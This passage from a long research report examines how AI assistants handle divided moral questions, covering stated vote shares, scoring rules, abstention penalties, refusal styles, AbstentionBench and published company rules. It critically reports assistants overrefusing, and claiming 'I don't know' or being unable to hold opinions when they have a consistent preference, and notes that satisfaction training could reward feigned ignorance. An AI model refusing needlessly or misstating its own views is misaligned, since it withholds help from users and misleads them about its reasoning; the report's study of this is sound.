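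As a remedy, *Speak vs. Know* proposes mixing the two distributions, with enough weight on the token probabilities that the top answer usually matches what the model would say. This raised the agreement between top answers from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the average distance from human opinion from 28.8% to 33.8%. That may be acceptable to someone who uses models to imitate survey respondents, but it is a bad trade for an assistant that reports how people voted, because the user wants to know what those people thought. Suppose a model states that 55% would tell the friend, but its token probability for "tell" is 98%. A mixture with a weight of 0.3 on the token probability would report 68%, which is further from the poll.

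The same model shouldn't present its 55% as a sign of its own uncertainty, since it would nearly always recommend telling. If it leans that strongly, it should state the vote share and its own view separately.

### Correcting shares with a little survey data

If a model's errors follow a pattern, a developer can correct them without retraining the model. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) did this for 15 models and three opinion surveys in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*. They fitted a regression to predict the survey's shares from the model's. For a new question, they put the model's shares through the regression and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

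On average, alignment rose by 16.3 points on a 100-point scale, and it improved in 94.8% of the settings. One to ten survey questions with known answers were often enough. Stated distributions improved least because their alignment was already the highest. For the five main models with an ordinary prompt, alignment rose from 80.1 to 85.1 for stated distributions and from 64.0 to 84.6 for distributions from repeated sampling.

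Some of this gain probably has little to do with the models' own estimates. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations of main model and method had the same corrected score, 80.3, although their original scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. Most likely, the regression had learned to give nearly the same distribution whatever the model's estimate was. That is a reasonable fallback when the estimate is poor, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know how one question differs from others. This kind of correction also can't separate two options that the model gave the same share.

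Real votes on the question itself are more informative. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) describes a setup in which the developer collects a small number of responses to a new question, fine-tunes the model on them, and uses it to estimate how everyone else would answer. For the cheating question, 20 votes alone would leave a margin of error of about 22 points, so a good estimate from related questions could improve accuracy, though it would help much less with 100 votes.

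### A score that is best at the true share

To train a model to state shares, a developer needs a score that is best when the stated share is the true one. Squared error on individual votes has this property. Let v be 1 if a randomly chosen rater says yes and 0 if they say no, let p be the true share of yes votes, and let q be the share the model states. The error on one vote is (q − v)². With probability p the vote is yes and the error is (1 − q)²; otherwise it is q². The expected error is therefore

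p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model controls only (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p. The other term depends on how divided people are. In the table, the true share is 0.52.

| Stated share q | (q − p)² | p(1 − p) | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0 | 0.2496 | 0.2496 |
| 0.50 | 0.0004 | 0.2496 | 0.2500 |
| 0.90 | 0.1444 | 0.2496 | 0.3940 |

When people are split about evenly, even an assistant that states the exact vote share has an expected squared error of about 0.25, because each vote is a 0 or a 1 and the share lies in between. If 95% of people agreed, the expected error would be only 0.0475. A developer who compares raw scores across questions will therefore mistake disagreement among people for errors by the model.

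The table also shows that 50% and 52% score almost the same. It would take about 9,600 votes to establish that 52% was the better statement, but fewer than 30 to rule out 90%. This two-point difference would also hardly matter to a user deciding what to do about a friend.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) defines as one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true distribution. Many scores that seem natural are not proper. Suppose 52% of raters said yes, and the model answers yes with probability q and no otherwise, earning 1 point if it matches a randomly chosen rater. It earns 0.5008 on average at q = 0.52 and 0.52 at q = 1, so it does best by always saying yes. Absolute error, |q − v|, where v is 1 if a randomly chosen rater said yes and 0 if not, is also best at q = 1.

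The choice of v determines what the number means. Training with the same formula produces a stated share if v records a rater's vote, and a credence if v records whether a claim turned out to be true. If a developer mixes the two kinds of data without labelling them, the resulting numbers will be neither stated shares nor credences.

### Training on the votes

The most direct method is to train on soft labels, which record the whole vote instead of only the majority answer. For the cheating poll, the soft label is (0.52, 0.48). The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss when trained on all 100 votes. It is also a proper score, so it is lowest at q = 0.52.

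Researchers have tried soft labels made from real rater votes, mostly for judging offensive language. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which models fine-tuned on soft labels outperformed models trained on majority labels. They tested whether prompting could replace fine-tuning. They told four small open models to consider several perspectives and asked for labels in various forms, including a probability for each answer. The models could produce several perspectives without examples, but adding examples to the prompt often failed to bring out the full range of human judgments.

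The votes may be more useful for correcting a model than for training it. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied ratings of cyberbullying severity. Temperature scaling, which softens overconfident predictions by a single constant, closed half the gap between the model's predictions and the raters' vote distributions without using those distributions. A 12-parameter correction that used them improved the fit further. Training the whole model on the distributions then reduced one measure of distance only from 0.233 to 0.228. A developer with limited money should probably try the correction before training the whole model.

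Zhang and colleagues trained distributional reward models that gave each response a mean and a variance. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes one whose predicted ratings can form several peaks. Its predictions had several peaks more often on examples where raters disagreed more, as they should for a response that half the raters love and half dislike.

Reinforcement learning can also use a proper score. In *SanSi* (2026), the model picks an answer, and its reward is 1 if the answer is correct or 0 if it isn't, minus the probability the model gave that answer. A developer could use the same rule for questions without a correct answer by replacing "correct" with "matches a randomly chosen rater". If 52% of raters chose "tell" and the model gave it a probability of 0.90, that answer would score 0.52 − 0.90 = −0.38 on average, and "don't tell" would score 0.48 − 0.10 = +0.38. Training would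 therefore shift probability towards "don't tell" until the probability of "tell" fell to 0.52, where both answers would score zero on average.

*SanSi* applies the rule to questions with correct answers. Over three training runs, the average gap between the model's probabilities and its actual success rate was 0.076, compared with 0.093 for ordinary supervised training, and accuracy was almost the same. The improvement is encouraging but modest, and it doesn't directly measure how the rule works on divided votes.

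A reward for matching votes has had some success on opinion surveys. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when the frequencies of its answers match those of a demographic group. Compared with a reward for accuracy alone, it reduced the distance from the survey distributions by 34.5% on familiar questions and by 14.6% on new ones, without reducing the accuracy of individual predictions. The smaller improvement on new questions suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to the training questions. The method also trains the model to answer in the right proportions, but not to state them. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes training that connects the two by teaching a model to sample from the distribution it states, including on opinion questions. However, if the stated distribution is wrong, the samples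 will have the same error.

| Method | What researchers tried it on |
|---|---|
| Soft labels, as in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* | Raters' votes |
| Distributions of rewards, as in *Diffusion Reward Models* | Raters' scores for AI responses |
| Regression on stated shares, as in Kambhatla and colleagues | Survey answers |
| Reward for matching a group's frequencies, as in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* | Survey answers |
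| Scoring-rule reward for single answers, as in *SanSi* | Questions with a correct answer |

A developer who already has the raters' votes may not need reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is the right tool when the developer sees only the result of the action the model took. When the label is known, minimising the scoring rule directly leads to the same optimum without sampling noise. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the vote share comes at the end of a longer written answer, because the developer can score the number and leave the model free to choose the words before it.

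*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) describes another method, which scores a whole set of sampled answers as one distribution and rewards each answer according to how much worse the set would be without it. An answer far from the correct value can earn a reward if the set was too narrow. So far, the method has been used to predict quantities, but it might suit polls with a scale of answers.

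### Checking stated shares

To check a trained model, the developer needs questions that people have voted on but the model has not seen. A common test is to group these questions by the vote share the assistant states. If it says "about 55%" for 200 questions, the votes on those questions should average about 55% yes. This is called calibration, and it is necessary, but it doesn't show that the individual answers are accurate. If 100 of the questions had 20% yes votes and the other 100 had 90%, the average would still be 55%, but every answer would be off by 35 percentage points.

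The developer should therefore also measure the distance on each question and average it. Total variation works for any set of options. For a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", an earth mover's distance is better because it accounts for how far along the scale the predicted votes were misplaced. Confusing "agree" with "strongly agree" then adds less to the distance than confusing it with "strongly disagree".

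*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) adds a test of whether the model can identify which questions are divisive. It compares the model's p(1 − p), which is largest at an even split, with the raters'. A model could do well on this test and still underestimate the disagreement on every question, for example by stating 80%, 90% and 98% where the votes were 50%, 70% and 90%. It could also get every majority backwards, since 20% and 80% have the same p(1 − p). The test is useful for deciding which questions to send to a larger panel, but not for checking the numbers users will read.

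The votes also contain chance error. With 100 raters, the standard error of a share near one half is about 5 points, half the 95% margin given earlier. Even an assistant that always stated the true population share would miss the vote by about 4 points on average with panels of 100, and by about 19 with panels of five, so no assistant can be expected to do better. To estimate the model's own error, the developer can take the squared difference between the stated share and the share s in a panel of n raters, then subtract s(1 − s)/(n − 1). The result for a single question is too noisy to mean much, so it should be averaged over many questions. For a stated share of 60% and a vote of 52 out of 100, the result is 0.0064 − 0.0025 = 0.0039, which corresponds to an error of about 6 points.

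### Errors that cancel between groups

A model can match the overall figures exactly and still be far off for each group. When the model in Wu and Bodhwani's example swaps the two groups' figures of 80% and 20%, total variation is zero for the population and 0.6 for each group. In the version of the invented poll that divides by age, an assistant that gave 24% for the young and 80% for the old would still report 52% overall, but a user who asked what people their own age think would get a number that is off by 56 percentage points.

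One remedy is to score each group separately, but that requires enough raters. With 50 in a group, the standard error is about 6 points, and splitting by age, sex and religion at once can leave only a handful of people in each subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani warn that fine divisions can also encourage unsupported assumptions about a group's members. It makes sense to choose a few groups in advance, based on what users are likely to ask about.

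Methods that improve the average result can make results worse for some groups. When Kambhatla and colleagues used a single regression to correct the stated shares for all groups, average alignment rose from 80.6 to 89.4 for Western Africa but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand. In general, alignment rose for groups that the models had described badly and fell for those they had described well. Each figure rests on only a few test questions, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

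Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group can produce a caricature. In the study by Meister and colleagues, simulated Democrats said they were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time, while real Democrats said so 33% of the time. Showing the model real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced this error.

Models may represent minority views less accurately than their average results suggest. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys from 12 countries and territories in Asia. The models generally matched opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minority groups. Asking in a local language helped only partly. The study used token probabilities, which tend to concentrate on one option and could therefore make any minority view look neglected. Repeating the study with stated distributions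 would be worthwhile.

### How people read the numbers

A correct percentage can mislead a reader who doesn't know what it is a percentage of. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked people in five cities what such a forecast means. The correct reading is that it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast like this one. A majority chose that reading only in New York. In the four European cities, people more often thought that it would rain for 30% of the day. The researchers concluded that forecasters should say what the percentage refers to. By the same reasoning, "52 of 100 raters" is a better answer to the cheating question than "52%".

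People also confuse shares with probabilities. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points, the candidate has about an 84% chance of winning. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes found that forecasts of the chance of winning made people more certain about the result than forecasts of vote share did, and confused many of them. An assistant that says "84%" about a close contest risks causing the same confusion. If it has to give both numbers, it should give each its own sentence and say what the number measures.

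The words around a credence can matter as much as the number. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were correct. Longer explanations made readers more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's actual confidence, readers judged its accuracy better. These were factual questions, so the researchers could compare confidence with the correct answers. On a moral question, an assistant could follow "I'm about 60% sure" with four confident paragraphs, and nobody could use a record of right answers to show that they were misleading.

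With vote shares, the concern is different: people may follow the majority. In *Are Public Opinion Polls Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?* (2014), Rothschild and Malhotra varied what people read about public support for several policies, and found that the figures influenced readers' own support. In *Moral Conformity in Online Interactions* (2017), Meagan Kelly and colleagues found that statistics about other people's answers also shifted moral judgments. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor report that giving randomly chosen comments on a news website a single upvote as soon as they appeared raised their final ratings by 25% on average.

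So a reported vote can pull people towards the larger side. These experiments predate today's assistants, and a 52–48 vote gives people much less of a majority to follow than 80–20 does. But some users may notice only which side is ahead, and the invented poll can't establish that. If the true share is 52%, a new panel of 100 would put "no" ahead about three times in ten. "People were about evenly divided" is therefore better than "a slight majority would tell", although both describe the same votes.

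A developer could measure how much the vote share sways users. All users would read the same account of both sides. Some would also see the 52–48 vote, some would see the same vote with the sides switched, and the rest would see no number. If users who read that 52 raters said "tell" chose to tell more often than those who read that 52 said "don't", the number would be influencing their decisions beyond the reasons given. The test could use hypothetical cases so that nobody acted on a false figure, and the researchers would have to explain the switch afterwards. The developer should also ask users what the number meant and count how many took it for the chance that telling is right.

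When the votes exist, the assistant might write:

"Of 100 paid raters who considered this question, 52 said to tell and 48 said not to. Another 100 might have leaned the other way, and the count doesn't show which side is right."

Without a poll, it has only an estimate:

"I don't know of a poll on this. I'd guess people would split fairly evenly, but I could easily be off by 15 or 20 points."

The assistant should keep this second wording until the developer has checked its estimates against real votes. If the estimates are within 5 points on similar questions, the assistant can give a narrower range.

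## Declining to take a position

An assistant that won't choose between telling the friend and keeping quiet still has to write a reply, and some replies help far more than others. Assistants usually abstain in one of five ways.

| Form | Example for the cheating question |
|---|---|
| Refusing the topic | "I don't give advice about other people's relationships." |
| Giving facts but no opinion | "I'd rather not pick a side, but two things may help. You can wait a day and still tell your friend, whereas you can't take the news back. And if the partner is sleeping with someone else, your friend's health could be at risk." |
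| Saying the answer is unknown | "I don't know whether telling would end the friendship, and I don't know of good evidence either way." |
| Asking what the user meant | "Did you see this yourself or hear about it? And are you asking what you owe your friend, or what would turn out best?" |
| Passing the question to a person | "Someone who knows the couple could judge this better than I can. Is there anyone you trust to keep it private? If you're afraid of how the partner might react, call a domestic violence helpline first." |

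The first form gives the user nothing, and some companies' rules discourage it. In the second, one fact favours waiting and the other favours telling. If both favoured telling, the assistant would be giving a verdict without admitting it. Asking a question only postpones the choice, because the assistant still has to decide what to do with the reply. Passing the question on works if the user has someone suitable to ask, but suggesting a therapist is not much help to a user who will see the friend in an hour.

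*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes offering an alternative from providing it in the reply itself. For example, "I can help you plan the conversation" only offers help, while "If you decide to tell her, you could start with 'I saw something on Friday that I think you'd want to know about'" gives the user words they can use straight away.

### "I don't know" and "I won't say"

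Li and colleagues also classify refusals by the reason given, since the reason affects who seems responsible. On the cheating question, the four types might read:

- No reason: "I won't answer that."
- Inability: "I'm an AI, so I can't take a view on this."
- Rules: "My guidelines don't let me take sides in personal matters."
- Ethics: "It would be wrong to interfere in someone else's relationship."

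In the second, the assistant blames its own limits, in the third it blames the company, and in the fourth it blames the user for considering it. In the fourth, the assistant also takes a side while appearing to decline, because it tells the user to keep quiet, as 48 of the raters would. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and found that most justified their refusals on ethical grounds. Ethical grounds make sense for refusing a request to hurt someone, but not for declining a question on which decent people disagree.

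When an assistant says it can't answer, that is often false. Suppose an assistant recommends telling the friend in 98 of 100 runs when it has to choose. If it then says "I don't know", the user may conclude that the arguments are evenly balanced and stop looking for better ones. The user also has no reason to ask why the assistant is holding back, or to check whether the facts it selects favor one side. "I'd rather not take a side on this" avoids the problem because it describes a decision, which the user can question.

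A developer can check for this with the 240 answers from the earlier test of whether a verdict is stable. If the recommended action changes with the wording, "I don't have a settled view" is true. If the model nearly always recommends the same action, that statement is false, but "I'm not sure" could still be true, because a model that is only 55% confident in one side might still pick it every time.

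### Rewarding abstention

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They also asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

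The usual remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses c, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward for answering is

q − c(1 − q) = (1 + c)q − c

This is above zero when q is greater than c/(1 + c), so the model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the question, so that the model knows how cautious to be. For a threshold t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t). (They pair a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but by their own formula it should be 3.)

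In an earlier attempt to train one model to follow different thresholds, the model behaved the same way at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to group relative policy optimization, the training method described earlier for coverage. In its standard form, the method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 at a threshold of 50%, and 1 and −9 at 90%. After the division, both pairs become +1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect.

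He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where large penalties would otherwise have dominated the training. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained more often, on about 49% of questions instead of about 19%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the requested 90%. It did worst on a set of hard factual questions, where it was right only about 5% of the time when it had to answer. Its accuracy on that set fell short of the threshold by 38 points on average, so it was poor at recognising which facts it lacked.

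### Using raters' votes as the answer key

A developer could apply the same rule to divided questions by counting a verdict as right when it matches that of a randomly drawn rater. The value of q is then 0.52 for "tell".

| Penalty c | Answer only above | Expected reward for "tell" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.52 − 0.96 = −0.44 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.52 − 4.32 = −3.80 |

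When the penalty c is 1, the model gives the majority's verdict, and when c is 2, it abstains. The model never abstains on a yes-or-no question if c is 1 or less, because the larger side always has at least half the votes. The decision to abstain when c is 2 is fairly robust to the choice of raters, because the poll's confidence interval, given earlier, keeps both sides below the 67% needed for an answer.

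The result does depend on how the developer divides the answers, even when the raters and their opinions stay the same. The hypothetical breakdown used earlier has three positions, held by 40, 30 and 30 raters. The most popular answer matches a random rater only 40% of the time, so even with c at 1 the expected reward is −0.20 and the model abstains.

When a question has a correct answer, raters' votes are the wrong standard for scoring a model. If raters split evenly over whether 0.999… equals 1, a model trained with c at 2 would abstain, even though the arithmetic is settled. If 90% of raters believed something false, the same model would score 0.70 on average by repeating the false belief.

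When no answer is correct, it isn't clear what the penalty c represents. On a factual question, it represents the harm of believing something false. A rater who would keep quiet and reads "I'd tell your friend" has only read an opinion they disagree with, and might prefer that to no answer. In the invented approval scores from the section on several views, raters who wouldn't tell gave the "tell" verdict 0.45 and the bare refusal 0.35. If real raters felt the same way, training with c at 2 would teach the model to give both sides the reply they liked least.

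A single penalty also treats both mistakes as equally bad, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores the size of an error. Suppose the penalty is 2 for wrongly telling, because the user can't take it back, and 0.5 for wrongly keeping quiet. "Tell" still has an expected reward of −0.44, but "keep quiet" now has 0.48 − 0.26 = 0.22, so the model would recommend the minority's choice, and the developer would have settled the moral question by setting the penalties.

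The random-rater rule is therefore better at detecting contested questions than at deciding how to answer them. Even to detect them, it needs a good estimate of the vote. If the estimate were off by as much as GPT-4's average error in the earlier comparison, the rule could give a confident verdict even with c at 2.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the largest public test of abstention, treats a direct answer to a moral question on which people disagree as a mistake. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, along with others that it should. The datasets fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, facts that may have changed since training, missing details, unclear intentions, and subjective questions. The subjective group includes controversial questions and moral dilemmas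 with no clear answer. The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

An AI judge decided whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Under its instructions for subjective questions, a reply can count as an abstention if it says there is no single objective answer, and such a reply might include "multiple perspectives". The better several-views answer to the cheating question would therefore probably count as an abstention, and so would "I don't discuss relationships". A high score doesn't show which of these two kinds of reply users are getting. The judge was also given a label stating whether the model should have abstained, which may have influenced its decisions in borderline cases.

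Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, abstained on 73% of the subjective questions, 79% of those with unknown answers and 53% of those with false premises. Larger models in the same family did hardly any better overall.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
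| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Both models became more accurate but abstained less often, by 24 points on average. When asked only "How many bolts in total does it take?", s1.1 treated the question as being about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. The models' reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers causes this by biasing models towards definite replies. Their evidence is mixed. They tested each training stage separately in another model family, Tülu 3. Training on preferences raised average recall by 10 points, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers then lowered it by only one or two. The experiment by He and colleagues shows that reinforcement learning can also increase abstention when the reward favours it. All the models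 in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

A system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention improved recall in both kinds of model. But the prompt also described the models as "unable to provide answers that ask your personal opinions". A model that repeats this to a user is claiming that it can't give opinions, when its developer has chosen that it shouldn't.

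### Giving a less precise answer

A model that abstains may withhold a less precise answer that it could give reliably. If it gives a different day each time someone asks for Einstein's date of birth, but always in 1879, it can safely give the year. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four models to do this. They sampled 20 answers to each question about where or when a well-known person was born or died, and used the most precise detail that at least 16 of them shared as the training target. If the answers had too little in common, the target was "I don't know".

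A wrong answer scores −1, an abstention 0, and a right answer up to 1, depending on its precision. After training, Qwen3.5-9B's average score on dates rose from 0.20 to 0.38. The largest model, Gemma 4 31B, improved on dates but got slightly worse on places. On new kinds of question, its answers from before training scored higher than its later ones more often than they scored lower, mainly because training had replaced abstentions with wrong answers.

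These questions were all factual, but the idea also suits the cheating question, where the less precise answer might be "Make sure of what you saw before you say anything." If 90 of the 100 raters would accept that advice and it is worth 0.3 of a full answer, then with a penalty of 1 it scores 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.17 on average, compared with 0.04 for "tell" and 0 for abstaining. These numbers are also invented, but the advice would score higher than "tell" even if it were worth only 0.16 of a full answer.

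The developer would have to measure agreement among raters rather than among the model's samples. A model that answers "tell" in 98 of 100 runs would easily pass the 16-out-of-20 test, and the training would then reinforce that answer.

### How users react to refusals

People may prefer a wrong answer to a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee et al., 2026), 599 people rated replies to 18 factual questions. Some replies were correct, some were false, and in most groups two or four were refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A model trained on satisfaction ratings may therefore learn to guess instead of declining to answer.

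Giving a reason for refusing made users more satisfied when refusals were rare. When two of 18 replies were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been due to chance. The reasons were that the system had found too little information or conflicting information, and the researchers assigned them without checking whether they were true of the model. An invented reason can therefore raise satisfaction, and training on satisfaction could reward an assistant for claiming not to know an answer it is unwilling to give.

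The refusals didn't lower people's overall rating of the system, although people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the system that never refused. The refusals also didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate, so an assistant probably can't earn a reputation for care just by declining more often.

Other studies mostly find that the form of a refusal matters. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial help the least negative. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that users generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives. As noted earlier, paid raters often disagree about which of two refusals is better.

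Some users leave after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared nearly identical prompts that a model answered in one conversation and refused in another, and measured how often users then sent another message. In seven of 13 combinations of model and dataset, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to do so. The other six showed no clear effect, and in one of those many users seem to have retried the request. Kireyev also cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on the site now called Arena, in which responses that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, compared with 36% for ordinary responses.

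The conversation logs don't show where people went next. Someone who left after asking about their friend may have opened another chatbot, phoned a sister or given up, and for a personal question the phone call could be a good outcome. Kireyev also studied only prompts that a moderation system had scored as risky, and many of the models were old.

Evidence on moral and political questions is much thinner. Nahar and colleagues left out politics and religion, and the PARETO study of political answers included no refusals. The closest evidence is the trust that people placed in Song and colleagues' balanced chatbot. But that chatbot gave arguments for both sides, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that gives none. A developer could include all five forms in the test suggested earlier, which compares how many users tell the friend after different replies, and ask the users a week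 later whom else they consulted.

### Does silence favour the status quo?

The earlier objection that silence favours one side applies to a hesitant user, but a user who has already started typing a message to the friend will probably send it. In personal decisions, the assistant's silence therefore favours whatever the user is already inclined to do, which differs from person to person. If 70% of users would say nothing to the friend without advice, that share stays the same when the assistant abstains. Whether 70% is too high depends on the question that divides the raters, so the objection alone doesn't establish that the assistant should take a side.

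The objection is stronger for laws and policies, because everyone lives under the existing rule until enough people want to change it. But chatbots favored existing plans in the climate study, so having them give advice instead of declining to take a position could strengthen the status quo.

Refusing is harder to defend when it is selective. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes refusals as gatekeepers that carry moral judgments. An assistant takes a side if it helps a user think of excuses for keeping quiet but won't help write a message to the friend. A developer can test for this by sending matched requests, such as "Help me tell her" and "Help me keep this from her", and comparing how often the assistant declines each.

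An assistant that declines to take a position can still offer a relevant fact or ask a good question. Either can change what the user does without the assistant choosing for them, while a bare refusal gives them nothing new to consider. When there is a deadline, the assistant should also explain what waiting means: "I'd rather not decide this for you, but if your friend is signing a lease with them tomorrow, waiting past tonight could mean your friend signs without hearing from you."

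## Choosing a rule and testing it as a whole

An assistant can give a verdict, set out several views, report a number or abstain, and it needs a rule for choosing among these responses. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for their models, and the two sets differ in how much they leave to the model's judgment.

### What the published rules ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address.

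The version from a year earlier (OpenAI, 2025) sets different rules for different kinds of questions. On a factual question, the assistant should follow the evidence. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". But it should still state plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong, and it should answer plainly when there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. The right reply to "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" is "Yes, of course they should!", and a reply that calls this a complex question breaks the rule. The assistant also may not avoid a topic only because it is controversial, since OpenAI regards refusal as a way of endorsing the status quo.

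Under these rules, the assistant would answer the cheating question by presenting several views. It could do the same for a moral question that split raters 95 to 5, but the minority view would get less space, because the assistant should give each position attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict, and there may be little evidence on a moral question. The amount of attention each view gets then depends on its acceptance, and the developer has to specify whose acceptance counts.

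It was hard to get a verdict from an assistant that followed the 2025 text. OpenAI approved two replies to the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?", and both withhold an opinion. One begins "I don't have any opinions on that", which is false if the model would nearly always choose the same side. When a user insists that the assistant pick a side, the approved reply has it flip an imaginary coin, which would also hide such a preference.

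The 2026 version seems to allow a little more. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults, and that users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective but the model shouldn't infer one from what they seem to want to hear. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) summarises this as permission to take a side when asked. But of the requests "Give me the case for telling her" and "What would you do?", only the first names a perspective.

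In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so the model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. A 52 to 48 split is a difficult case, but one passage he quotes does help with it. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it mustn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. An assistant could therefore ask how the user will feel about the message tomorrow, but it shouldn't stall because it expects regret.

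Anthropic relies more on judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith concede that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. They reserve rules mainly for cases where errors would be very serious, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. They also worry that a narrow rule can teach a model something broader. If Claude were trained to recommend professional help on every emotional topic, even when that didn't serve the person, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. The same could happen to an assistant trained to recommend a therapist in response to every relationship question.

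Under the constitution, a model should be reticent on divisive topics mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. This standard is close to the epistemic criterion that Dearden proposed for teachers. It is better than counting votes, but harder to audit. Anyone can count how often a model takes a stance on moral questions, but checking its judgment requires reading many replies and deciding whether each one suits the question.

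OpenAI has consulted the public about its rules. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people, not yet a representative group, reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit later public input with several improvements in September 2025, including clearer language in the chapter that contains the rule on objectivity. The people consulted helped to write the rules, which is different from being polled on each question. Under the 2025 rule, the model itself had to recognise which questions had no valid opposing view.

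### The companies' tests of political balance

Both companies have also published tests, which cover only politics. Anthropic's test of even-handedness, released in November 2025, consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair are for the same kind of help but take opposite political sides, for example an essay in favour of each party's health policy. A Claude model grades whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused.

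OpenAI's October 2025 test uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions and with different degrees of emotion. A model grades each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, expressing political opinions as its own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason.

| | How it identifies a contested question | Who judges the replies |
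|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, 2025 version | By kind of question, with examples | – |
| Claude's constitution | By whether informed, reasonable people disagree | – |
| Anthropic's test | Anthropic chose the political topics | A model |
| OpenAI's test | OpenAI chose the political topics | A model |

Neither test uses raters' votes to choose its questions. Matched requests reveal favouritism well, but they can't show whether the two sides deserve equal treatment. A model that argued equally well for and against the safety of a well-tested vaccine would look even-handed. The tests also can't show whether a model distinguishes a question that divides people 50 to 50 from one that divides them 95 to 5, because nobody measured the division.

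### What people get from ChatGPT

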